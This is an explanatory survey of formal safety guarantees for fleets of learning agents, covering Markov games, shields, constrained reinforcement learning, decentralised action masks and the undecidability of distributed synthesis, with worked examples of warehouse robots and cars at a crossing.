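# Formal safety guarantees for fleets of learning agents: preventing collisions and congestion

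## Learning agents, safety properties and what a formal guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee for learning agents is a mathematical proof that machines which learn their own behaviour will obey a stated rule, such as never colliding, as long as stated assumptions hold. The demand for such proofs comes from places where many of these machines share space, such as warehouse floors, low-altitude airspace, motorways and city streets. The subject combines reinforcement learning with formal methods. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a drone, a car's driving software) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Formal methods are techniques of logic and mathematics for proving that a computer system meets its specification. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*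 (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the combined task as finding the best behaviour that satisfies a formal specification.

Formal safety guarantees are hard to give for learning agents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent has to explore to learn what its actions lead to, and exploring includes trying dangerous actions. Even after training, nothing in the learning method itself rules out an unsafe choice. Safety is harder still to guarantee when several learners share a space, because each can be safe by its own standard while the group collides or gets congested. Researchers have much stronger proofs against collisions than against congestion.

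### Several robots on one floor

As an example, suppose robots move around a warehouse floor of 10 × 10 cells. Each robot occupies one cell and at every step picks one of five actions: north, south, east, west or wait. It receives a reward when it reaches its pick-up point and a small penalty for each step on the way.

For a single robot the usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this model has room for other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He turned instead to an older model from game theory, the Markov game (or stochastic game). As Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a Markov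 game has these elements:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set of states, where a state on the warehouse floor lists the cell of every robot;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose choices at one step together form the joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ);
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward function for each agent, which may differ from agent to agent;
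- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. An agent's policy, π*ᵢ*(*aᵢ* | *s*), gives the probability that agent *i* picks each of its actions in each state, and learning means changing this policy.

One central program could learn a single policy for the whole floor and send every robot its orders. Alternatively, the robots could be independent learners, which have no central controller. Each independent learner updates its own policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches with two agents on an 11 × 11 grid. The independent learners improved faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in any state, while the central program had 36 combinations of the two agents' actions. Both approaches eventually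 reached the same optimal solution.

### Why yesterday's test does not cover today

Suppose robots A and B stand on opposite sides of an empty cell. In yesterday's test, B waited 99 times out of 100 in this position, so A ran a 1% risk of collision by driving in. Overnight, B learns that driving in earns a higher reward, and it now does so 60 times out of 100. A's move now ends in a collision 60% of the time, although neither the floor nor A's policy has changed.

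The general form follows from the transition function. From the standpoint of agent *i*, the probability that its own action *aᵢ* leads to state *s*′ is an average over everything the others might do:

*Tᵢ*(*s*′ | *s*, *aᵢ*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × ∏ π*ⱼ*(*aⱼ* | *s*)

The sum runs over all combinations of the other agents' actions, and the product runs over all agents *j* other than *i*. The floor's physics, *T*, stays fixed, but *Tᵢ* changes because the policies π*ⱼ* change with every update. Each learner therefore adapts to an environment that shifts as the others adapt, which is called non-stationarity. This also weakens convergence theory. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known proofs for several learners cover only restricted kinds of game, in some cases just two agents with two actions each.

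A test samples runs under one joint policy, so its result holds only for that policy. Littman's paper gives an early demonstration. He trained policies for a simple football game on a 4 × 5 grid, two of them with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Both won over 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. When Littman froze each of these two policies and trained a new opponent specifically against it, the win rate fell to zero. Two other policies, trained to expect the worst possible opponent, still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against such challengers. The fall to zero is an extreme case, because football opponents are rewarded for beating each other, while warehouse robots have no reward for colliding. But the frozen policies were the same in both tests, so the drop came from the change of opponent. Freezing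 policies after training removes the problem only if every agent's policy is frozen, which is hard to arrange where several companies share a street and each ships its own updates.

### Safety, liveness and three operators

A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. Researchers in formal methods divide such statements into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any violation of a safety property can be detected from a finite record. For example, "no two robots ever share a cell" is a safety property because, if two robots enter one cell at step 40, the first 40 steps are enough to show the violation. "Every robot reaches its goal" is a liveness property because a robot might still arrive no matter how long it has been circling. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into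 a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues classify "every request must be answered within five time units" as safety because, once the five units have passed, the record shows whether the request was answered in time.

Engineers often write both kinds of property in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about a run, which is the whole sequence of states a system passes through. Three of its operators are enough to express most traffic rules.

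| Operator | Symbol | Holds when | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □ | the statement is true now and at every later step | □ (no two cars are in the same part of the junction) |
| Eventually | ◇ | the statement is true now or at some later step | ◇ (the waiting car has crossed) |
| Next | ○ | the statement is true at the following step | if the light is amber, ○ (the light is red) |

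The operators combine. □ (a car is waiting → ◇ that car crosses) requires that no car ever waits for good.

Collision avoidance between robots is a safety property of the group. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish local properties, such as keeping clear of a wall, from global ones, which depend on the joint state. A robot can keep clear of a wall by itself, but whether it stays more than a minimum distance from its neighbour depends on both robots' positions, and therefore on both their policies.

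Safety alone is also easy to satisfy, because a fleet that never moves never collides. A liveness property, such as a drone eventually reaching its destination, rules that out, but proving it usually requires an extra assumption about the agents. A run-time check can keep the destination within reach by stopping the drone from draining its battery before it gets there. Proving that the drone eventually arrives takes a further assumption, for instance that it keeps trying random actions now and then.

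Congestion is harder to define because it is a matter of degree. The liveness property "every waiting car eventually crosses" is a weak requirement, since a car can wait a week before crossing and still satisfy it. A numerical limit is more demanding. "The queue never exceeds 20 cars" is a safety property, because the arrival of a 21st car is a conclusive violation. A cap on the mean delay over one day is also a safety property, because that day's record shows whether the cap was exceeded. A cap on expected delay, the average over all possible runs, is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because no single run can show a violation, and proving it requires different mathematics. Whether any queue limit can be met also depends on demand. If cars arrive faster than the junction can discharge them for long enough, no controller can keep the queue within the limit.

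### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has a model, assumptions about the other agents, a property and a proof. On the warehouse floor they might look like this.

In the model, each robot moves exactly one cell per step in the commanded direction, and all robots move at the same time. The assumptions cover what the other robots may do. They may do anything, or they may have to follow some rule, such as giving way to traffic from the right. The property is □ (no two robots share a cell). The proof shows that the property follows from the model and the assumptions.

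A common form of proof is induction. A person or, more often, an algorithm finds a set of states that includes the system's starting state and contains no collisions, and checks that no permitted joint action leads out of it. A run of any length therefore stays in the set and never reaches a collision. The proof depends on which actions are permitted and not on the agents' policies, so it still holds when learning changes those policies, as long as something restricts the agents to permitted actions. Often this is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training and use. Engineers compute the shield by working backwards through the model from the collision states.

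Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate such a guarantee with two drones on a grid. One learns to deliver a package. The model treats the other as an adversary that tries to hit the learner, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how that drone behaves. The shielded learner never collided during training and learned the delivery in a fraction of the time that an unshielded learner took. Assuming an adversary can also make a shield impossible to compute, because in a narrow enough aisle the adversary can always force a crash and no action is safe. The designer must then weaken the property or assume better behaviour from the others. Assuming better behaviour gives the robots more room to move, but the guarantee lapses as soon as a human drives a forklift into the aisle.

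The model can also be wrong. If wheels slip on a wet floor and the model does not include slipping, the robots can still collide even though the proof is valid. A proof about positions does not establish that the camera reported them correctly, either.

### Penalties, expected costs and every possible run

Much of the work called safe reinforcement learning does not prove safety for every run. The approaches are easiest to tell apart by what each one permits.

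The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty, say 100 points, from the reward for every collision. If a shortcut earns a robot 2 extra points and carries a 1% risk of a crash, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so a good learner will take the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 300 points deters the learner from that shortcut, but not from another that earns the same 2 points at a risk of 0.5%. Whatever the penalty, the learner will still risk a collision when the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a weighted sum of reward and penalties needs careful tuning and does not guarantee that any limit holds.

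Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a budget. The designer defines a separate cost *c*, for instance 1 for each collision, and a limit *d*. The learner then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γ*ᵗ* *rₜ*] subject to E[Σ γ*ᵗ* *cₜ*] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over all runs under π, *rₜ* and *cₜ* are the reward and cost at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Many algorithms solve this with an adjustable penalty λ. After each round of training they raise λ if the estimated cost exceeds *d* and lower it if there is slack, so that the price settles where the budget holds. This is a real improvement on a guessed penalty. It still constrains an average. Leaving discounting aside, a limit of 0.01 permits one collision per hundred runs, and the learner may well collide more often while λ is still finding its level.

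Even when every robot stays within its collision budget, collisions can be frequent across a fleet. If each of 100 robots is allowed an average of 0.01 collisions per run, their individual totals can add up to one per run. Each collision involves two robots and is therefore counted twice, so the fleet can average one collision every two runs.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe multi-agent constrained learning as a young field with many open problems. One method they name is Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization, which was proposed for safe control of several robots. In Garg and colleagues' comparison of methods, constrained multi-agent learning has safety guarantees in theory but not in practice, while shielding has them in both. But shielding requires known dynamics, which constrained learning does not. The choice therefore seems to depend on whether anyone has a good enough model of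 the fleet, and for some fleets nobody has one.

A guarantee over every possible run rules out any violation within the model, however improbable the sequence of events. Where that is too strict, designers can instead bound the probability of a violation, but checking each step separately may not enforce the bound. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the chance of failure within four steps must not exceed 10%, and one action carries a 10% risk each time it is taken. A shield that checks each step without counting earlier risks will allow the action every time, because the agent could still stay within the limit by behaving perfectly safely afterwards. An agent that takes the action four times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

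Ruling out all risk can also reduce performance. In the second drone experiment, which included wind and buildings, a shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a longer route and lowered its final reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

### How quickly the joint state grows

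A proof that covers every run has to account for every state the group can reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. On the floor of 100 cells, *n* robots have 100*ⁿ* joint states and 5*ⁿ* joint actions.

| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3,125 |

For five robots, excluding the states in which robots already share a cell still leaves about 9 billion of the 10 billion states. Checking every joint action in all 10 billion means checking about 31 trillion combinations. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shielding methods can handle models with up to billions of states, so five robots on a small floor are already near the limit, and a warehouse may run hundreds.

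This growth is exponential because each new robot brings its own position and its own actions. Albrecht and colleagues caution that not every multi-agent problem grows this way. If designers divide a fixed set of controls among more agents, the number of joint actions stays the same. In a fleet of vehicles, though, each added vehicle increases that number.

A shield can use a smaller model by ignoring anything that doesn't affect safety, such as where a package is going. The model must still include positions, because a collision depends on where both robots are. The proof could also be split among the robots, with each reasoning only from what it can observe, but most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case.

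## Two agents at a crossing: why separately safe agents can collide

Splitting a safety proof among agents is already difficult with two cars that have two actions each. Suppose the cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment from different roads. Each chooses 0 (wait) or 1 (go) without knowing what the other will choose, and they crash only if both go. With car 1's choice written first, the safe joint actions are

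*S* = {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}

Two cars can each pass a safety test and still collide at a crossing. Suppose one company tests car 1 against a car that always waits. Car 1 goes every time and never hits anything. Another company tests car 2 the same way and gets the same result. When the two cars meet, both go and they crash. Each company correctly found that going is safe if the other car waits, but neither tested the two cars together.

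### Why the safe set does not divide between the cars

If the cars cannot communicate, each needs its own action mask, *M*₁ for car 1 and *M*₂ for car 2. Because the cars choose independently, any action in *M*₁ can coincide with any action in *M*₂. The masks are therefore safe only if every combination is in *S*, that is, only if the product *M*₁ × *M*₂ is a subset of *S*.

*S* is not a product. *M*₁ must contain 1 to allow (1,0), and *M*₂ must contain 1 to allow (0,1), but then the masks also allow (1,1), which is the crash. So no pair of masks can allow all three safe joint actions and exclude the unsafe one.

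The most cautious designer would allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other car does. Going fails that test for both cars, so both masks shrink to {0}. The only joint action left is (0,0), so the cars never crash, but they never cross either. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use the same example to show this drawback in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

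The loss grows with the number of cars. If ten cars compete for a space that holds one, there are 11 safe joint actions, because either all ten wait or exactly one goes. Separate masks can keep at most two of the 11, since only one car's mask can include "go".

### A controller, a priority or a promise

A central controller keeps all three safe joint actions available. It observes both cars, picks a joint action and sends each car its part, so it can let either car go first, depending on whose trip is more urgent. It needs a fast, reliable link to both cars at every step, and both cars have to obey it.

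A fixed priority rule doesn't require the cars to exchange messages, but the designers must agree on it in advance, and both cars must recognise when it applies. If car 1 always has right of way, its mask is {0,1} and car 2's mask is {0} while both are at the line. Once car 1 has cleared the crossing, car 2's mask widens to {0,1}. The rule excludes the joint action (0,1), in which car 1 waits while car 2 goes, and this is a loss if car 2 is an ambulance. The rule also doesn't ensure that anyone crosses. Car 1 may still wait, and if it learns to wait forever, car 2 must wait too. Forcing car 1 to go, with masks {1} and {0}, would prevent this but leave the cars nothing to decide.

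Car 2 could instead promise always to choose 0, as in an example from Adalat and colleagues. Car 1 can then safely have "go" in its mask, but car 2 stays at the line for ever. A more useful promise is "wait until car 1 has crossed", which their logic can express with an operator named weak until. Car 2 satisfies this promise even if car 1 never crosses, so it is still a safety property and does not guarantee progress. Car 2 also needs a shield that enforces its promise, and someone must prove that all the promises together imply the shared safety property.

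At this crossing, the promise and the priority produce the same masks. Promises are more flexible because a learner can try several and keep the one that earns the most reward.

### Splitting a central shield into separate masks

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of priorities. Their algorithm takes a finished centralised shield and, for each state, splits its safe joint actions into one mask per agent:

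1. Pick any safe joint action. Each agent's mask starts with its own part of that action.
2. Take an agent and an action outside its mask. List every new joint action that would become possible if the mask included it, given the other agents' current masks.
3. Add the action if all the new joint actions are safe. Otherwise reject it.
4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

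One pass is enough because the masks only grow. An action that could cause a crash when the algorithm rejects it could still cause that crash later.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (0,0) at the crossing, so both cars have the mask {0}. It first tries adding "go" to car 1's mask. The only new joint action is (1,0), which is safe, so car 1's mask becomes {0,1}. It then tries adding "go" to car 2's mask. This would allow (0,1) and (1,1), and the algorithm rejects it because (1,1) is a crash, even though (0,1) is safe. The final masks, {0,1} and {0}, keep two of the three safe joint actions and give car 1 right of way.

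The result depends on arbitrary choices. Starting from (0,1), or considering car 2 first, gives car 2 the right of way. The algorithm does not use rewards, so it may well discard the joint action that is most valuable to the fleet.

Some shields also have memory. A centralised shield may move to a different internal state depending on which joint action the agents took, so an agent that cannot see the others' actions may lose track of that state. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to work out the shield's next state from what it observes. This problem does not arise at the crossing, where the cars' positions determine the shield's state.

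Melcer and colleagues proved that the resulting masks enforce whatever the centralised shield enforced, provided that every agent can calculate the same safety-relevant description of the current state. They also proved that each agent always has at least one allowed action. They call this property "deadlock-free", but it holds even when two cars are allowed only to wait, which is deadlock in the ordinary sense.

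The experiments suggest that the loss is small on average. On four grid maps, from 8 × 10 to 10 × 23 cells, two robots had to swap places without entering the same cell or passing through each other. Computing the centralised shield took about five minutes, and splitting it into separate masks took under 30 seconds. Of the 25 joint actions, the centralised shield allowed 23.30 on average and the separate masks 22.07, a loss of about 5%. But this average includes many positions in which the robots are far apart and nearly every joint action is safe. The loss is larger when both robots are heading for the same cell, as at the crossing.

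The robots trained as independent learners for 2.5 million steps. In testing, robots with either kind of shield committed no violations. Unshielded robots averaged as many as 12.3 violations per 100 episodes on one map and none on some others. Robots with separate masks usually earned about as much reward as those with the centralised shield, but on the SUNY map with random starting positions they earned 73.1 against 78.1, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

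The proof also depends on the model behind the centralised shield. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones, even though the grids had only two robots. Their later paper, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proposes a way to learn shields without being given a model or a safety specification, but it covers only agents that can observe the whole state.

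### When the cars see different things

In fog, the two cars may not have the same information, and the car with the worse view should have priority. Suppose car 1 can see car 2, but car 2 cannot tell whether car 1 is there. Car 2 then needs a single mask containing only the actions allowed both with and without car 1 present. If car 1 has priority, car 2 may not go when car 1 is present, so it also has to wait when the crossing is empty. If car 2 has priority, it can go in either situation, and car 1 sees it and gives way.

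A poor choice can even leave an agent with no safe action. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents and two states. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 needs a different action in each state but can't tell which state it is in, so no action is safe for it. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it or not as the state requires.

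The priorities in different states therefore have to fit together. For every state, the 2024 method first lists all the ways to split the safe joint actions into masks that cannot be enlarged. The crossing has two such splits, {0,1} with {0} and {0} with {0,1}. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then picks one split for each state. An agent's mask for each observation contains only actions that the chosen splits allow in every state that could produce that observation, and the solver must leave at least one action in every mask. Trying all combinations of splits would take exponential time, but modern SAT solvers can often handle very large problems.

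The solver does not check whether the remaining actions are useful, so a mask that contains only "wait" meets its conditions. Melcer and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect the solver's shield to perform better than one built from arbitrary splits when both methods succeed.

They tested the method with robots that see only adjacent cells and have to move at every step. Each robot has a flashlight that shows the other robot if it is within five cells. The flashlight works for one step and then has to recharge. The SAT-based method produced a shield for this problem, but the 2022 method and arbitrary choice did not. The table gives the average reward on a 6 × 6 grid.

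| Recharge time (steps) | Separate masks, current view only | Separate masks, one past view added | Centralised shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

As the robots see each other less often, the masks have to exclude more actions, and performance falls steeply. Remembering one past view recovers much of the loss, because a robot that saw an empty neighbourhood a moment ago can still move safely. Performance falls far less with the centralised shield, but that shield uses information that the robots do not have. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, however, masks with one past view scored 57.2, ahead of both the centralised shield and no shield, whose results varied widely between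 runs.

Memory matters even more for agents that see nothing. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from two blind agents on a small grid. Their observations never change, so a mask based only on the current observation would allow the same actions at every step. But the agents can follow a timetable. At the crossing, car 1 could go at step 1 and car 2 at step 2, if both know the starting position and count the steps together.

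In this method, the designer writes such a plan as a sequence of sets of safe states, with branches and loops where needed. A compiler turns the plan into a machine that tracks where the group could be and how far the plan has advanced. The compiler then derives a smaller machine for each agent, which tracks every situation consistent with what that agent has observed and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If no action qualifies, the agent's shield fails and permits none. The PRISM model checker can calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of such a failure, and of a collision, without access to the agents' policies.

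Yang and Yoshida compared two plans using agents that picked at random from their allowed actions. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 72.7% of runs. No agents collided under either plan, though the study counted only two agents in one cell as a collision, not agents swapping cells. The more cautious plan mostly kept the agents in place, and both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. Under the more permissive plan, both reached their targets in 92.9% of runs when they could see two cells away. When they could see nothing, both reached their targets in 29.5% of runs, and the shield failed in 32.5%. With three agents that could see one cell away, the shield failed in 41.4% of runs.

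These failures qualify the record of zero collisions. When a shield fails, it cannot guarantee that any action is safe, but a moving car must still act. The SAT-based method reports its failures before the agents start running, which is safer but leaves the designer without a shield.

### No algorithm works for every case

The SAT-based method sometimes reports failure although a safe shield may exist. No algorithm can remove every failure of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable, as Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*. In that problem, an engineer has several processors, a diagram of which signals reach which processor, and a specification in temporal logic. The engineer must find one finite-state program for each processor so that together they satisfy the specification whatever the environment does, or establish that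 no such programs exist.

*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) describes an environment and two independent processors as the simple arrangement for which synthesis is undecidable. Two cars with separate cameras and no link between them fit that description. No algorithm can decide, for every specification two such cars might have to meet, whether they can meet it. The crossing itself has only four joint actions, which anyone can check by hand.

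Finkbeiner and Schewe also showed that the problem is undecidable exactly when two processors whose programs are not yet fixed each receive information that the other cannot fully deduce. They called this an information fork. Without one, we can rank the processors by how much information they have, and an algorithm can solve the problem for any specification. Checking a diagram for forks is quick.

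This suggests two ways to avoid the problem with the two cars. If car 2 sends everything it sees to car 1, car 1 has at least as much information as car 2 and the fork disappears. Car 1 doesn't need to send anything back. Alternatively, the engineer can fix one car's program in advance and then only has to find the other.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. *Synthesizing Distributed Systems* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) describes a hierarchical arrangement as a line of processes with information flowing in one direction. For this arrangement, the problem is decidable but "nonelementary", which means the computing time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and so on).

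Practical methods therefore narrow the problem further. The 2022 method gives all agents the same safety-relevant information. The 2024 method lets them see different things but limits how many past observations they may use. Yang and Yoshida have a person write the plan. Each restriction makes the computation finite, but the method may then miss a shield that exists.

### Shields that only change the odds

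Designers can also avoid a hard mask altogether. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied shields that make risky actions less likely without forbidding them. Each agent has a model that estimates *P*(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in state *s*. The shield changes the agent's policy π to

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) / *P*π(safe | *s*)

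where *P*π(safe | *s*) is the average safety of the original policy in that state. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a car at the crossing goes with probability 0.8, and its model rates going as 70% safe and waiting as 100% safe. The average safety is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, so the shield lowers the probability of going to 0.56 / 0.76, or about 0.74. By the model's estimate, the risk of a crash falls from 24% to about 22%. But if both cars use this policy and this shield, they both go in about 54% of encounters, compared with 64% without shields. The 70% rating is wrong because it depends on the other car usually waiting.

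Chatterji and Acar proved that shielded policies are at least as safe as the policies they started from, and strictly safer if any of the original policies violated its shield. The comparison uses each agent's own safety model and holds in expectation, not at every step. It doesn't limit the number of crashes, and a policy that improves on a dangerous one can still be dangerous. The guarantee is absolute only for actions that are certainly unsafe under the agent's model, because the formula gives them zero probability.

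In return, the designer only needs to model the parts of the state that matter for safety, and the agents can learn from the unsafe actions they occasionally take. The method also scales linearly with the number of agents, although evaluating each shield's logic becomes computationally demanding as the number of states and actions grows.

### When only some agents have a shield

Public roads normally have a mix of shielded and unshielded agents. Chatterji and Acar tested groups of five agents, shielding anywhere from none to all of them. Their experiments used games about cooperation, so "safe" means following a rule of good conduct, and none of the results concern physical collisions.

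In a public goods game, each of five agents either keeps its coins or puts them into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and divides it equally among the agents. An agent gets back only *f*/5 of each coin it contributes, so when *f* is between 1 and 5, the group gains from every contribution but the contributor loses. The shielded agents always contributed. For *f* in this range, total cooperation and reward rose with the number of shielded agents.

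Part of that rise is automatic, because the shielded agents cooperate. With parameter sharing, agents also use a common neural network, so what the shielded agents learn changes the unshielded agents' behaviour too. Cooperation was at least as high with full sharing as with less sharing or none. But when the average *f* was 0.5, so that every contribution destroyed value, unshielded agents that shared a network with shielded ones still contributed more and earned less.

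Results were similar in a hunting game on a grid, where agents could gather plants alone for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one, with a penalty for hunting alone. The number of stags caught rose with every additional shielded agent. With full parameter sharing, two shielded agents out of five were enough to put the group well ahead of groups with less sharing. As more agents had shields, the groups with full sharing also incurred the most penalties for failed solo hunts.

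The influence on unshielded agents depended heavily on the shared network, so it should carry over best to cars that one company trains together. There is little reason to expect it between cars that different companies train separately.

Hard shields have a different problem in mixed traffic. Melcer and colleagues state that their method creates a protocol and assumes that all agents follow it. If only car 1 has a shield and its mask is {0,1}, an unshielded car 2 can enter the crossing at the same time as car 1. To be safe against a car that follows no protocol, car 1 must return to the worst-case mask {0} and wait until the other car has gone.

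## Robots on a grid: one central shield or several regional ones

On a floor larger than the crossing, an algorithm has to work out which joint actions are safe. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) adapted such an algorithm to several learners in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They described their paper as the first to provide safety guarantees, written in temporal logic, for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already computed shields for groups of agents that plan their behaviour in advance, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues judged that none of those methods applied directly to learners.

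Their paper compares a centralised shield, which observes all the robots and corrects their joint action, with factored shields, each of which handles only the robots currently in its region of the floor. In both designs, the robots must communicate with a shield at every step, which the decentralised shields at the crossing do not require.

### How an algorithm computes a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for a single learner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the multi-learner version with a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. At every step, each robot moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. A robot earns 10 points for reaching either end and loses 1 point in a collision.

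The computation has five steps:

1. Write a coarse model of the floor as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the corridor it tracks only the distance *d*, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, and how each joint action changes it. At the start, *d* = −1.
2. Write the safety property as a second automaton, which enters an error state on any violation. In the corridor, a violation occurs when *d* = 0 or when robots in neighbouring cells drive into each other.
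3. Combine the two automata into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the model with a state of the property. In every turn the environment supplies an observation and the robots then choose a joint action. The robots win if they never reach the error state.
4. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the robots can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does.
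5. Build the shield. It lets a joint action through if the next state is in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a joint action that keeps the game there.

The property needs a separate condition for neighbouring robots because they can swap cells. If blue moves right and orange moves left from their starting positions, *d* jumps from −1 to 1 without being 0. Three of the nine joint actions at the start cause a crash: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay), with blue's action written first. With one empty cell between the robots, only (right, left) causes a crash.

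Könighofer and colleagues explain how to find the winning region by working backwards. The algorithm first marks only the violating states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a dangerous state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

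In the corridor, the algorithm adds nothing to the set of violations, because two robots that haven't collided can always stay where they are. Planning ahead matters more for systems that cannot stop at once. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If it opened at 94 litres, another 6 litres could arrive before it could close, so the shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres.

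For a search-and-rescue mission, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building the model from low-resolution satellite images and leaving the robots to learn the details of the terrain. But the model has to allow for everything that might happen in the real environment that affects safety. A model that tracks only the distance between robots, for example, doesn't include where the corridor ends. If the orange robot is in cell 6 and tries to move right, the wall stops it, and the blue robot will hit it by moving right from cell 5. A model in which (right, right) always keeps the robots apart would not predict that crash, so the designer has to include the walls or stop robots from driving into them.

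In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins if an event occurs that the model rules out, so the shield has no plan for such events. Könighofer and colleagues note that designers need a fallback, such as braking or landing, for a system that leaves the winning region.

### Correcting as few robots as possible

A good shield also interferes with the robots only when necessary, a requirement known as minimal interference. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield meets it. For every action the shield blocks, they can construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything the agent has observed, in which the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards.

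With several robots, a shield can correct an unsafe joint action in more than one way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that the shield should change the actions of as few robots as possible. If the blue robot stays in cell 3 and the orange robot tries to enter it, the shield makes orange stay where it is and leaves blue's action alone. It also gives orange a penalty of 1 point, so orange can learn to avoid such moves without crashing.

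Under this condition, the shield changes as few robots' actions as possible, regardless of how much each action changes. Suppose blue chooses right and orange chooses left. Stopping both robots changes two actions, while stopping only one leaves the other driving into it. The smallest correction therefore turns one robot around. The shield can choose (right, right), so that orange retreats and blue follows, or (left, left), so that blue retreats and orange follows. The condition doesn't determine which robot should give way, and the penalty goes to the robot whose action the shield changed.

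The shield corrects the robots' actions after they have chosen them, whereas the masks at the crossing limited the choice beforehand. Alshiekh and colleagues define both versions. They warn that penalizing corrected actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

A shield's corrections can also affect whether learning converges. According to Könighofer and colleagues, an algorithm that converges for a single agent still converges with a shield, as long as the shield's corrections stay fixed. Convergence isn't guaranteed when several agents learn at once, even without a shield, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could only check it by experiment. Their shielded agents converged in those experiments.

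### Regional shields and border requests

The game for a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of robots, so factored shields divide the grid into regions and each shield covers one. In the corridor, shield 1 could cover cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 could cover cells 4 to 6. A robot would then change shields when it crosses between cells 3 and 4.

Suppose orange wants to move from cell 4 into cell 3 while blue stays there. At every step the algorithm goes through three phases:

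1. It assigns each robot to the shield for its region. Orange's move crosses a border, so it concerns both shields. Shield 2 receives it as a request to leave and shield 1 as a request to join.
2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its region and replaces any unsafe one with a default action, which in the corridor is "stay". Shield 2 approves orange's request to leave. Shield 1 refuses its request to join, because blue is in cell 3.
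3. The algorithm compares the answers. Orange may cross only if both shields approve, so it stays in cell 4.

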